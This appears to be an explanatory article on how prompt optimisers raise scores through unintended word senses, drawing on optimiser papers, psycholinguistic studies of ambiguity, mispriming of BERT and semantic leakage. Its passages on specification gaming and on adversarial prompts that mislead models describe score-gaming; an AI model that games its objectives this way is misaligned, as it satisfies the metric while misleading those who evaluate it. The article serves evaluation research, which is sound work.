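# How prompt optimisers exploit ambiguous words, and what this means for evaluations

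## Prompt-editing optimisers, their objectives and word senses

A prompt-editing optimiser is a program that repeatedly changes the words of a prompt, the text a user gives to a language model, and keeps the changes that raise a score. Engineers use these programs to make a model more accurate at a task without retraining it. Safety researchers use them to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour before a model is released, and attackers search for such inputs in much the same way. The score is a number computed automatically from text, such as the probability that the model will continue a story with a chosen word.

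Prompt optimisers can fail in a particular way when a word has more than one meaning. Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes a model expect the word "bat" in a story about cricket. An optimiser can raise the probability of "bat" by adding stumps and pads to the story, but it can also do so by adding a dark cave, in which case the researcher learns nothing about cricket. Adding the cave is a wrong-sense exploit, meaning an edit that raises the score because the model takes a word in a sense other than the one the task-setter intended. An evaluator who looks only at the score will count this edit as a success.

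### Tokens, probabilities and logits

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one may take several. From the tokens so far, the model computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. If z_w is the logit of token w, then

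P(w | context) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The logit difference is the gap between the logits of two possible next tokens. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels, and z_a − z_b equals the natural logarithm of P(a)/P(b). A difference of 0 means that the two tokens are equally probable. A difference of 2 makes the first about 7.4 times as probable as the second.

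The meaning of a logit difference depends on which token the target is compared with. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) compares the target with whichever other token has the highest logit, so a positive value means that the target is the model's top prediction. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for programs that rewrite a passage to change what a model does next, compares the target with one fixed "source" word, the word that the original story leads to. An optimiser can raise this second score by making the source word less likely, without making the target more likely. For example, if the target's probability stays at 0.02 while the source word's falls from 0.40 to 0.004, the logit difference rises from −3.0 to +1.6.

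### The optimisation loop

A prompt-editing optimiser starts from a prompt, which may be a person's draft or random tokens. It proposes edits, scores each edited version, keeps the best and repeats the process from there until it runs out of rounds. Optimisers differ mainly in how they propose edits. In its overview of the field, *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes both AutoPrompt, which uses gradients to choose tokens, and methods such as APE and OPRO, in which a language model writes the candidate prompts.

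A gradient is a list of slopes that show how fast the score would change with a small change in each input. Tokens cannot change by small amounts, since nothing lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains how gradient-based optimisers get around this. The program represents each position in the prompt as a row of zeros with a single 1 at the place of the current token. Multiplying that row by the model's table of token vectors gives the same result as looking the token up, but multiplication, unlike a lookup, has a slope. One backward pass through the network then estimates how the score would change if any token in the vocabulary were put at any position. The program draws replacements from the tokens with the best estimates, builds a batch of prompts with one swap in each, and runs the model on them to get their real scores.

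The gradient gives only a rough estimate of each swap's effect. Cardoso and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of tokens with the swaps' actual effects and found that the swaps that improved the score were spread almost evenly over the ranks, though the top ranks held more than their share of the large improvements. The gradient narrows the search, and the scoring step determines which edits are kept.

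A current optimiser of this kind is BayesPO. Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, give each prompt ρ an "energy", which the program tries to lower:

U(ρ) = −log P(ρ) − Σ_i log P(y_i | ρ, x_i).

The x_i are a few example inputs, and the y_i are the outputs the user wants for them. The first term is small when the prompt reads like probable text, and the second is small when the prompt makes the desired outputs probable. The program visits the prompt's positions in random order and uses the gradient to sample a replacement token for each. It accepts or rejects each replacement by a rule that sometimes accepts a worse prompt, so that the search can escape local minima. It then returns the lowest-energy prompt it found. On 24 small language tasks, starting from prompts that APE had produced, the program raised average test accuracy from 60.04% to 63.23%.

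*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of candidate prompts. In each round, it runs one of them on a few training examples and collects the score and any text the evaluation produced, such as a compiler's error message. A language model then uses the record of the run and this feedback to revise the prompt. If the revised prompt scores better on the same examples, it joins the pool and is scored on a larger validation set. GEPA doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

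Some rewriting methods use "textual gradients", a term borrowed from calculus. In ProTeGi, as *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) describes it, a language model looks at the cases where a prompt failed, writes a criticism of the prompt (the "gradient"), and revises the wording to address it. The term is misleading. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave such an optimiser wrong answers to learn from. If the criticisms worked like true gradients, this would have made the prompts worse. They found no significant loss of test accuracy on three datasets, though the experiment was large enough only to have a good chance of detecting a big drop, not a small one. They think the most likely explanation is that the rewriting mostly improves the format of the answers and general instructions, such as to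 reason step by step, and seldom draws on any particular question.

### Text-level objectives and specification gaming

GEPA and BayesPO propose edits in very different ways, but both typically score them with a text-level objective. This is a score that a program computes from strings, token probabilities, activations or embeddings, with no separate measure of what the text means. An exact-match test on the model's answer uses strings, while BayesPO uses token probabilities. Cardoso and colleagues used activations, the numbers inside the network, to search for prompts that maximise one internal feature. Embeddings are vectors that represent whole words or passages, and a program can score two texts as similar if their vectors are close together.

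The prompts that Zhou and Ou print show how far such a score can drift from the prompt's meaning. In one task the model must name the larger of two animals. The starting prompt wrongly specified the more intelligent one, and accuracy was 51%. The optimised prompt doesn't mention animals. It is an instruction to take two numbers and find the one that is "more significant", yet accuracy rose to 66%. On another task, Membership, the energy fell from 324 to 147 while test accuracy fell from 81% to 49%, because the new prompt had gained a length requirement that probably suited the six examples in the objective and little else. More examples might fix the second problem, but they won't help when the score leaves out something the task designer cares about in every example, as this one leaves out the sense of a word.

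Specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective without achieving what its author wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched should turn to gold also applied to his food, and with a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. Prompt optimisers produce cruder cases. Thompson and colleagues had to reject every prompt that contained the target word, because otherwise the search often just repeated it several times. Graham and colleagues list three shortcuts open to gradient-based methods, which are inserting the target word, using conjunctions that reverse what a sentence implies, and using alternative meanings of a word. Their example of the third is a story in which "rash" should have meant hasty but instead meant a skin complaint.

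The usual defence against degenerate prompts is a fluency penalty, a term in the objective that lowers the score of text a language model finds improbable. In the form that Thompson and colleagues use, the program maximises

f(t) − λ × (average of −log P(token | preceding tokens)),

where f(t) is the original score of prompt t and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The average in brackets is the cross-entropy of the prompt, and its exponential is the perplexity; high values of either mean unlikely text. Their search for prompts that make a model say "dog" shows the trade. One result, "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", has a perplexity of 91 and a logit difference of 0.97. Another begins "canine reading Bh triv", reaches a logit difference of 4.62, and has a perplexity of 18,840. According to *BayesPrompt* (2026), no earlier method gets both high confidence on the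 task and text that reads as human.

Cross-entropy measures fluency fairly well. On a small set of examples, Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between negative cross-entropy and human ratings. Cross-entropy is less useful for meaning. Cardoso and colleagues had three raters judge, for 60 internal features, how clearly the optimised prompts showed the pattern each feature responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to the standard gradient method made no significant difference to the ratings, and heavier penalties weakened the activations. Such a penalty can remove gibberish, but it cannot remove the cave from the cricket story, because "They stopped at the mouth of a dark cave" is good English.

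### Senses, homonyms and polysemous words

A sense is one of the meanings a dictionary would list for a word form. "Light", for example, can mean "not dark" or "not heavy". A homonym is a word form whose senses are unrelated, such as "bat" (the animal and the club). A polysemous word has related senses, such as "chicken" (the bird and its meat).

The border between polysemy and homonymy is disputed. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, sets out three criteria for deciding whether a word's senses are related: speakers' intuitions, the word's history, and whether people store the meanings in one mental entry or several. Many words count as polysemous by the first two criteria but as homonyms by the third. An evaluator can spot an exploit without settling this, since either kind of word can be read in an unintended sense, but related senses are harder to tell apart.

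There are rough tests for whether a word has two senses. One, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), is to use the word once in both senses. "The colours are light" and "The feathers are light" are both fine, but "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a joke, which suggests that "light" has two senses. Another test is whether the word can be both applied to something and denied of it without contradiction. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true of a riverside, but "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot be true of anyone, because "aunt" has one general sense that covers the sisters of either parent.

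Vagueness is different from ambiguity. "Bald" has one relevant sense but no sharp boundary, so competent speakers will hesitate over whether some people are bald. An edit that thins a character's hair may make "bald" more probable without changing the word's sense.

Metaphor is closer to a borderline case. In Liu's example, someone watches a friend swing along the monkey bars and says "John is a gibbon". The speaker is conveying something about John's agility that no dictionary lists under "gibbon". A figurative use becomes an ordinary sense when speakers repeat it for long enough. "Deadline", for example, once meant a line that a person would be killed for crossing. Such changes are gradual, so whether some uses count as ordinary senses will remain a matter of judgement.

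Look-alike characters are the reverse of an ambiguous word. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same on most screens but have different codes. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a machine can easily tell two such strings apart, while a person may find it very hard. The word "bat" is the same string in both of its senses, but a person can tell at once from the rest of the sentence which one is meant.

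### One probability for all the senses

A model's vocabulary has one entry for the string "bat", and so the output has one logit and one probability for it. To see what that probability can conceal, it helps to split it up. Let s stand for the meaning that the next word is going to express. The rules of probability then give

P(word | context) = Σ_s P(s | context) × P(word | s, context).

The first factor is the chance that the text is about to express meaning s. The second is the chance that, if so, it will use this word rather than another. For example, a flying mammal might be called a "bat" or a "pipistrelle". Meanings that the word cannot express add nothing to the sum.

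In an invented example, a story about a summer holiday reads "Sam climbed into the loft. [editable sentence] Behind the boxes Sam found a". A researcher wants to know what would lead the model to expect cricket equipment, and uses "bat" as the target word. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that "bat" is the word chosen half the time when the animal is meant, and also half the time when the cricket equipment is meant. One candidate edit fills the gap with "There were droppings on the floorboards", and the other with "The stumps and pads were already in the car".

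| Version | Club | Animal | P("bat") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.036 × 0.5 = 0.018 | 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002 | 0.020 |
| Droppings | 0.040 × 0.5 = 0.020 | 0.160 × 0.5 = 0.080 | 0.100 |
| Stumps and pads | 0.196 × 0.5 = 0.098 | 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002 | 0.100 |

Both edits raise the probability of "bat" from 0.02 to 0.10, but with the droppings, 0.078 of the 0.080 increase comes from the animal sense. The logit difference does not separate the two edits either. If the rival word "ladder" stays at 0.10, the difference rises from −1.6 to 0 in both cases. Both sentences are also fluent, so these measures give an optimiser no basis for choosing the second edit, and it would keep the droppings if they raised "bat" to 0.11.

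In practice, some senses may have an advantage. An optimiser that swaps one token at a time will favour whichever sense a single token can raise the most, and some senses have a very strong associate, a word that brings them to mind almost by itself (psychologists call this effect priming). A language model that rewrites the whole sentence, with the task's aim stated in its instructions, is perhaps more likely to propose the stumps, although the score still doesn't reward it for doing so.

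The split into senses is part of the analyst's model. The network's activations may encode something about the two kinds of bat, but its next-token output contains no P(s | context), so the figures in the table could not be read off any real system. Estimating them takes a separate procedure, such as word sense disambiguation, which means choosing from a list the sense a word has in a given context. The list is also a choice, because dictionaries differ in how finely they divide a word. The sum also assumes that each use of the word has exactly one of the listed senses. This is fairly safe for "bat", except in puns, but less safe for polysemous words. In Liu's sentence "The book is interesting but weighs two kilos", the book is both a text and an object, and it is not obvious which sense the analyst should assign the probability to.

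## How people settle on the meaning of an ambiguous word

People seldom notice that a word they are reading has a second meaning, because they settle on one within a fraction of a second. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people do this, mostly by measuring how quickly they respond to words. The experiments show which meanings become available, in what order, and how much a neighbouring word can affect which one the reader settles on.

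### Semantic priming

The standard tool is the lexical decision task, in which a person sees a string of letters and presses a key to show whether it is a real word. Although the question isn't about meaning, people answer faster when they have just encountered a related word. Psychologists call this gain in speed semantic priming and the earlier word the prime.

Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed twelve high-school students two strings at once and asked whether both were words. Some pairs were common associates, such as "bread" and "butter". The researchers made other pairs by shuffling the second words, which gave combinations such as "bread" and "doctor". Correct answers took 855 milliseconds on average for the associated pairs and 940 for the shuffled pairs, a difference of 85 milliseconds with a standard error of 19. The difference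 exceeded 30 milliseconds for eleven of the twelve students. The researchers tentatively explained this by proposing that memory stores associated words close together, so that looking up one makes the other quicker to reach.

The largest test so far, with more than 25,000 participants and 19 languages, found a smaller average effect of 31 milliseconds (95% confidence interval 29.8 to 31.5). The effect appeared in every language. The materials probably explain part of the difference, because Meyer and Schvaneveldt chose the first or second most common associate of each word, while the newer study used pairs chosen by how similarly people use the two words in text. The average is well established, but the estimates for individual words and people are less reliable. When the researchers split the data in half at random and compared the halves, the estimated reliability was 0.56 for words and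 only 0.08 for people, which is too low to identify people who are especially easy to prime.

Priming also depends on what people are trying to do. According to Hoedemaker and Gordon (2014), it is very robust when people judge isolated words but limited when they read ordinary text. In their experiment, people judged whether a string of letters was a word and, if it was, looked ahead to the next string. Priming was robust even though these responses were much quicker than key presses, which suggests that the weak effects in ordinary reading come from the reader's goal and not from measuring them with eye movements.

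"Priming" also refers to a very different line of research, in which words are supposed to change people's behaviour. In 1996 Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age. Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with more participants and automatic timing, and found no slowing. In a follow-up, the slowing appeared only among participants whose experimenters expected it. Several other well-known results of this type have also failed to replicate. They involve a long chain from a word to a person's behaviour, usually with a single measurement per person. These failures are no reason to doubt semantic priming, where researchers measure the response to another word a moment later, over many trials.

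### Swinney's experiment with "bugs"

Psychologists use semantic priming to find out which meanings of an ambiguous word are active in a listener's mind. If hearing "bugs" speeds up the response to "ant", the insect meaning was active, and if it speeds up the response to "spy", the hidden microphone meaning was active too. This method only works if spoken words can prime printed ones. In *Semantic facilitation across sensory modalities in the processing of individual words*, Swinney, Onifer and colleagues (1979) found that they can, because people recognised a word on a screen faster after hearing a related word.

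Swinney's main experiment, also from 1979, used short spoken passages. In one, a man was not surprised to find spiders, roaches and other bugs in the corner of his room. The spiders and roaches made it clear that "bugs" meant insects. Just as the word "bugs" ended, a string of letters appeared on a screen, and the listener had to decide whether it was a word. It could be "ant", "spy" or the unrelated "sew". Some versions left out the spiders and roaches, so that "bugs" could mean insects or listening devices, and some replaced "bugs" with "insects".

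Listeners responded faster to both "ant" and "spy" than to "sew", even when the sentence had mentioned spiders and roaches. When "insects" replaced "bugs", they responded faster only to "ant", so the word "bugs" itself must have caused the faster responses to "spy". In a second experiment, Swinney showed the letters several syllables later, and listeners responded faster only to "ant". Both meanings had been briefly active before the context selected one. Onifer and Swinney (1981) point out in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension* that listeners become aware only of the selected meaning, so asking them what they thought of would not have revealed the other.

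Other experiments measured how long the unwanted meaning lasts. *Automatic Access of the Meanings of Ambiguous Words in Context* (Seidenberg, Tanenhaus and colleagues, 1982) describes an earlier experiment in which people heard sentences such as "John began to tire" or "John lost the tire" and then read a word aloud from a screen. When the word appeared immediately after "tire", people were faster to read both "sleep" and "wheel". When it appeared 200 milliseconds later, they were faster to read only the word that suited the sentence.

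Till, Mross and Kintsch (1988) used written sentences, including one about townspeople who find that every building has collapsed except the mint. For roughly the first third of a second after "mint", readers were quicker to recognise both "money" and "candy". By 400 milliseconds, "candy" had lost its advantage. Readers became quicker to recognise "earthquake", which the sentence implies but does not mention, only between half a second and a second after "mint". They apparently had the meanings of "mint" before they worked out what had happened to the town.

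### Whether context can keep a meaning out

Exhaustive access is the view that people briefly activate every meaning of a word, whatever the context. The alternative view, selective access, is that a suitable context stops the meanings that don't fit it from becoming active at all.

Hogaboam and Perfetti had already objected in 1975 to the kind of evidence that seems to favour exhaustive access. On their account, people try a word's meanings in order, from the most common to the least, and stop at the first that fits the context. Most experiments used words whose two meanings are about equally common, so half the listeners might start with one meaning and half with the other. The averages would then show both meanings as active, even though many listeners considered only one.

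Onifer and Swinney tested this with sixteen ambiguous words whose main meaning came to mind first for at least 75% of students (89% on average). They put the words in sentences that favoured either that meaning or the rare one. In sentences that favoured the common meaning, an ordered search would succeed at the first attempt, so the rare meaning would never become active. But immediately after the word, people were faster to recognise words related to either meaning. A second and a half later, they were faster only for words related to the meaning that fitted the sentence. This is strong evidence against a search that always stops at the first meaning that fits.

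The opposing evidence comes mainly from contexts that contain a word closely associated with one meaning. In a 1976 experiment that Seidenberg and colleagues discuss, people saw "river", then "bank", then a third word. "Water" had an advantage as the third word and "money" had none, as if the financial meaning had never become active. Seidenberg and colleagues looked for the same effect in spoken sentences and varied the kind of context across experiments.

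In their first experiment, Seidenberg and colleagues used neutral clauses, such as one in which John buys the straw. As soon as the clause ended, participants read aloud words related to the two meanings of "straw" ("hay" and "sip") 49 milliseconds faster than they did after an unrelated word. An unambiguous word such as "wheat" gave about the same gain for "hay". At 200 milliseconds, the gain was 33 milliseconds for ambiguous words and 59 for unambiguous ones. Since 33 is a little over half of 59, this is about what one would expect if each listener had by then kept only one meaning, even though nothing in the clause favoured either. Seidenberg and colleagues speculate that holding two readings open takes effort and that people make a quick guess.

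In the second experiment, the sentence described a farmer buying the straw. "Hay" now had an advantage at both delays, but "sip" had none at either. It was 9 milliseconds slower than the unrelated control at first and 11 milliseconds faster later, and neither difference was significant. The third experiment used sentences that pointed to one meaning without containing any word closely related to it, as in "Go to the store and buy a spade". Both meanings were again active at first, and only one was still active at 200 milliseconds. It seems that the word "farmer", rather than the general sense of the sentence, kept "sip" from having an advantage in the second experiment. A single related word can favour a meaning before the ambiguous word appears, whereas knowledge about shops and purchases helps people choose only afterwards.

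This result has two limits. When one meaning was a noun and the other a verb, as with "rose" in a sentence about a gardener, even an associate did not keep out the other meaning. The farmer experiment is also less solid than its pattern suggests, because the key interaction was significant in the analysis that generalises across people but not in the one that generalises across words. It is therefore uncertain how well the finding extends to other ambiguous nouns.

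Recordings of electrical activity from the scalp give another reason to doubt that people retrieve every meaning of a word before they consult the context. *Words in context* reports that the effects of association between words and of wider context have a similar time course, and that context can weaken the effects of association. It concludes that the two processes run in parallel and partly depend on each other. Most of this evidence fits a middle position, in which people usually activate several meanings but context can give one of them a head start.

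### Common and rare meanings

Many ambiguous words have one meaning that is much more common than the others. "Boxer", for example, usually means a fighter and less often a breed of dog. Psychologists call the most common meaning dominant and the rarer ones subordinate. They usually measure dominance by asking people for the first meaning, or the first related word, that comes to mind. A word is biased if one meaning is clearly dominant, and balanced if its two main meanings are about equally common.

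Eye-tracking shows how dominance affects ordinary reading. Rayner and Duffy (1986), in *Lexical complexity and fixation times in reading*, found that people looked longer at ambiguous nouns than at matched control words only when the ambiguous nouns were balanced. Duffy, Morris and Rayner (1988) then compared sentences in which the helpful context came before the ambiguous word with sentences in which it came after. When the context came first, it favoured the rarer meaning of the biased words. Balanced and biased words behaved in opposite ways.

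| | Neutral text before the word | Context before the word favours one meaning (the rarer one, if biased) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced word | Slower than control | About as fast as control |
| Biased word | About as fast as control | Slower than control |

The reordered access model is one explanation for why readers slow down at some ambiguous words. *Do resource constraints affect lexical processing?* (Leinenger, Myslín and colleagues, 2017) describes it in detail. In this model, all of a word's meanings become available, each at a strength that depends on how common it is and on the preceding context. The meanings then compete, and the competition takes longest when they are evenly matched. A balanced word has two meanings that are about equally common, so in neutral text they are about equally strong and the reader slows down. Helpful context strengthens one of them, and the delay disappears.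 A biased word has one dominant meaning, which is much stronger than the other in neutral text. Context that favours the rare meaning makes the two about equally strong, and the reader slows down. This delay is called the subordinate bias effect.

According to *The Processing of Lexical Ambiguity*, the effect appears only when the rare meaning is so rare that it comes to mind only about 10% of the time, and when the control word is as common as the ambiguous word in all its meanings together. The choice of control matters because a rare meaning is in some ways like a rare word. In one eye-tracking experiment, people looked longer both at ambiguous words used in their rare sense and at unambiguous words as uncommon as that sense. After the ambiguous words, though, they spent longer on the following text and looked back more often than after the unambiguous ones. In another experiment, very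 strong context removed the initial delay when the rare meaning accounted for 8% to 30% of uses, but not when it accounted for under 7%.

In another eye-tracking experiment, changing one word in the context was enough to lead some readers to the wrong meaning of a biased word, at least at first. Some people read that a man with a toothache had a crown made by the best dentist in town. Others read the same sentence with "king" in place of "man". People spent less time on "crown" in the second version, where "king" also supported the dominant, royal meaning. They then spent longer on the words about the dentist, which ruled that meaning out.

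According to the capacity-constrained model, readers who meet an ambiguous word before any clue to its meaning try to keep both meanings in mind, but gradually lose the rarer one as their memory fills up. The rarer meaning should then be harder to recover when the clue comes later. Leinenger and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read moderately biased words in neutral sentences, with a short or long stretch of text before the clue. The rarer meaning was harder to recover than the dominant one, but the length of the gap made no difference. Readers may have chosen the dominant meaning at once, or they may have kept both in proportion to their frequency with little effort. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because both predict the same reading times.

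### The effect of a recent encounter

How strongly a person favours a word's dominant meaning can change, even in adulthood. In 2013 Jennifer Rodd and her collaborators had people listen to sentences that used ambiguous words in their less common sense, and later gave them the same words alone. Listeners who had heard "fans" in the sense of supporters were 30–40% more likely than others to take the word that way. The increase is relative, so if 20 in 100 people would normally think of supporters, 26 to 28 would after hearing the sentence. Psychologists call this effect word-meaning priming.

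Semantic priming usually fades within seconds, whereas word-meaning priming was still measurable after 20 to 40 minutes, but only if the person had met the ambiguous word itself. Sentences that expressed the same meaning through a synonym had no lasting effect. People seem to adjust the link between the word and the meaning when they meet the word, but not when they merely think about the meaning. The adjustment carries over from reading to listening and vice versa. In a later experiment, three encounters with the rare meaning had more effect than one if they were spread out, but not if they came in quick succession.

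Rodd, Cai and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of recent and long-term experience on access to word meanings*, tested the effect outside the laboratory. They placed ambiguous words in a radio programme and tested about 1,800 listeners over the internet. The primed meanings came to mind more often than usual, although the effect shrank quickly over the first 40 minutes. They also tested 213 recreational rowers on words such as "feather", which in rowing means to turn the blade flat. Rowers gave the rowing meaning more often if they had rowed that day, typically eight hours earlier. Those who had been rowing for more years also gave it more often. Those who had rowed that day had probably met these words several times, in a setting that mattered to them, so this doesn't imply that one sentence would have an effect all day.

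The benefit extends to reading. *Learning about the meanings of ambiguous words*, a study that used short narratives, describes the adjustment as a form of learning that helps people follow texts and conversations in which a rare meaning recurs. In *Readers Use Recent Experiences With Word Meanings to Support the Processing of Lexical Ambiguity*, Parker, Taylor and Rodd report eye-movement evidence that readers draw on such recent encounters. Meeting the word earlier in the same sentence also reduces the subordinate bias effect, but readers still have difficulty when earlier text conveys the rare meaning without using the word.

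### Related and unrelated senses

Most of these experiments used homonyms. People often process polysemous words, whose senses are related, differently. Frazier and Rayner (1990) tracked people's eyes as they read sentences in which the clue to an ambiguous word came late. With homonyms such as "pitcher" (the jug or the baseball player), readers had trouble when the clue pointed to the rarer meaning. They had much less trouble with words such as "newspaper" (the object or the company that publishes it). A plausible reason is that readers don't need to commit themselves to one sense of "newspaper" until the sentence requires it, but must choose a meaning for "pitcher" before they can interpret it at all.

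Related senses and unrelated meanings also differ in how they affect the recognition of single words. Meyer and Schvaneveldt mention an experiment from 1970 in which people identified ambiguous words as real words faster than unambiguous ones, and for decades psychologists treated this as a benefit of ambiguity in general. Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2002) used dictionary entries to separate the two kinds of ambiguity. Words with many related senses, such as "twist", were quicker to recognise, but words with unrelated meanings, such as "bark", were slower because their meanings compete. The earlier benefit probably came from related senses, which most ambiguous words also have.

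Researchers still dispute whether people store a word's related senses separately. Klein and Murphy (2001) asked people to judge whether phrases made sense. People were slower to accept "wrapping paper" after "daily paper", where "paper" means a publication, than after "shredded paper", where it means the material. Switching between related senses slowed them about as much as switching between the unrelated meanings of a homonym. Klein and Murphy concluded that people store a word's related senses separately, much as they store unrelated meanings.

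Studies by Ekaterini Klepousniotou and her colleagues suggest otherwise, at least for some words. In 2008 they grouped ambiguous words by how much their senses overlap. When the overlap was high, as with "rabbit" for the animal and its meat, the preceding phrase and the dominance of a sense had weaker effects than when it was low. In 2012 they recorded brain responses to words that followed an ambiguous word. A homonym such as "pen" mainly made words related to its dominant meaning easier to process, while a polysemous word made words related to either sense easier, as if both senses drew on a shared core of meaning.

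The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. "Polysemy" covers both words with closely related senses, such as "rabbit", and words whose senses have drifted far apart. The two senses of "paper" that Klein and Murphy compared, a material and a publication, are fairly distant. Words with closely overlapping senses may well have a single entry in memory, while those with distant senses behave more like homonyms. Reading and response times also measure storage only indirectly. People could store two senses separately and still switch easily between them if each makes the other more available.

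### Which words are easiest to tip towards an unintended sense

We can use these findings to predict which words an edit could most easily push into the wrong sense for a human reader, though language models may not follow the same pattern. We should be somewhat cautious with these predictions, because most of the experiments measure how quickly a meaning becomes available, not whether people settle on it. The spying sense of "bugs" was available to Swinney's listeners even though they almost certainly understood the word to mean insects. We therefore can't work out from a gain of 30 milliseconds how many people would be misled.

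Balanced homonyms should be the easiest to push toward an unwanted meaning. Their meanings start out about equally likely, so a small advantage can decide between them, and people seem to choose a meaning even when the text favours neither. Adding a word closely associated with the unwanted meaning before the homonym should work best, as with "farmer" before "straw". A sentence that only makes the unwanted meaning more plausible should have less effect at first, though it can still determine the final reading.

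When a writer intends the rare meaning of a biased word, the dominant meaning is already active and competes with it, even when the context favours the rare one. A small edit can therefore be enough to move readers to the dominant meaning, as the example of the king with the toothache shows. Moving readers from the dominant meaning to a rare one should be much harder, especially if the rare one makes up less than a tenth of the word's uses. Dominance also varies between people. Someone who rowed that morning may find a sentence about feathering ambiguous when most readers would not, so ratings from one group may not hold for another.

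Grammar should prevent some ambiguous words from being misread. Once a sentence has made clear that "rose" is a noun, a reader will not take it as the past tense of "rise", even if it is surrounded by words associated with rising. An edit could change the reading only by changing the structure of the sentence, which is a larger and more visible change than adding a word. Grammar doesn't separate the meanings of "bat" in this way, because the animal and the club are both nouns.

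An earlier use of the same word in the unwanted sense should also make readers more likely to choose that sense. The effect lasts for minutes, so the earlier use could be some distance away. A synonym would not have this lasting effect. In a long text, a passage about "bats" in a cave could affect how a reader takes a later "bat", while a passage about pipistrelles at the same distance probably would not.

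When a polysemous word has closely related senses, such as "newspaper" for the object or the company, both senses are available and compete little, so a small addition to the text might be enough to move a reader from one to the other. But readers may not have committed to either sense in the first place, and may pass between them without slowing down. Reading times are therefore a poor guide to whether the sense of such a word has changed, and experimenters would do better to ask readers directly what they took it to mean.

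## How added words change the sense a model takes

Adding words to a text can make a model more likely to continue with a related word, an effect that resembles semantic priming in people. It can also change the sense in which the model takes a word already in the text, which can produce a wrong-sense exploit. The two effects are hard to tell apart in English text but easier to distinguish in translation and image generation. For example, German has separate words for the animal and the club that English calls a "bat", and a picture of a bat must show an animal, a club or both.

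### Misprimed questions

An early experiment, now mostly of historical interest, used BERT, a model that fills gaps in sentences. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) gave BERT statements with a missing word, such as "Birds can …", and added a wrong answer, which they called a misprime, in front, as in "Talk? Birds can …". Without the misprime, the largest version of BERT gave "fly" a log-probability of −0.5 and "talk" −2.8. With it, "talk" rose to −0.2 and "fly" fell to −2.5. The logit difference between "talk" and "fly" therefore went from −2.3 to +2.3, so "talk" went from about a tenth as probable as "fly" to about ten times as probable.

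Kassner and Schütze used only statements that the model had completed correctly, so its accuracy before mispriming was 100%. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with four kinds of misprime, on two of their sets of facts.

| Misprime | Example before "Munich is located in …" | General facts (7,034) | Birthplaces (386) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Dinosaurs? | 22.1 | 11.7 |
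| Right answer to a similar question | Somalia? | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| Wrong answer the model already ranked highly | Prussia? | 59.9 | 99.5 |
| The same, then 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? | 41.2 | 98.4 |

A random word did much less harm than a wrong answer that the model already treated as plausible. The effect also persisted across a long stretch of text. Twenty intervening sentences such as "Good to know." removed less than a third of the loss on the general facts and almost none of it on the birthplaces.

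Kassner and Schütze assumed that people would ignore the misprimes. This is probably right for a question about birds, but they didn't test it. A bigger limitation for studying word senses is that the misprime is itself the wrong answer, so the model may simply have copied it. Thompson and colleagues ruled out the same shortcut by rejecting every prompt that contained the target word. To show that an added word acts through association, an experimenter has to measure its effect on a different word.

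### Semantic leakage

Semantic leakage is a language model's tendency to produce text related to a word in the prompt that should not affect the answer. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues introduced the term in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). In their best-known example, OpenAI's GPT-4o continued "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver".

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control that left out the irrelevant concept. For example, the control for "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" was "His favorite food is". They collected answers from 13 models and used embeddings to compare each answer with the concept, here "koalas". A pair scored 1 if the answer to the full prompt was closer to the concept than the control answer was, 0 if it was further away, and 0.5 if they were equally close. The Leak-Rate is the average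 of these scores, and a model that never leaks should get 50%.

All 13 models had leakage rates well above 50%, ranging from 66.8% to 78.1% on one similarity measure. Llama models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, generally leaked more than the same models without it. These models are now old, but the measure is still in use. If some answers always leaked and the rest fell either way by chance, a rate of 75% would mean that half of all answers leaked, not three quarters. The rate also depends on the embeddings. GPT-4 scored 61.2% with one method and 84.4% with another on the same answers. For the largest Llama model, two human annotators found a rate of 66.7%, lower than any of the three automatic figures.

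Most leaks don't involve a change of sense, since "yellow" means the colour throughout, but leaks from idioms do. One prompt described a woman giving a man the green light for a project, and the man then sending out invitations in an envelope of some colour. GPT-3.5 made the envelope bright green, although the "green" in "green light" doesn't describe the colour of anything in the story. The literal sense influenced the finished text, whereas Swinney's listeners soon lost the unwanted sense of "bugs".

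One explanation of leakage is that the model builds a picture of the person and chooses a food to suit someone who likes koalas. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this by giving the concept to somebody else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models tested, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, still leaked, so the presence of the word was enough to cause leakage. Four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

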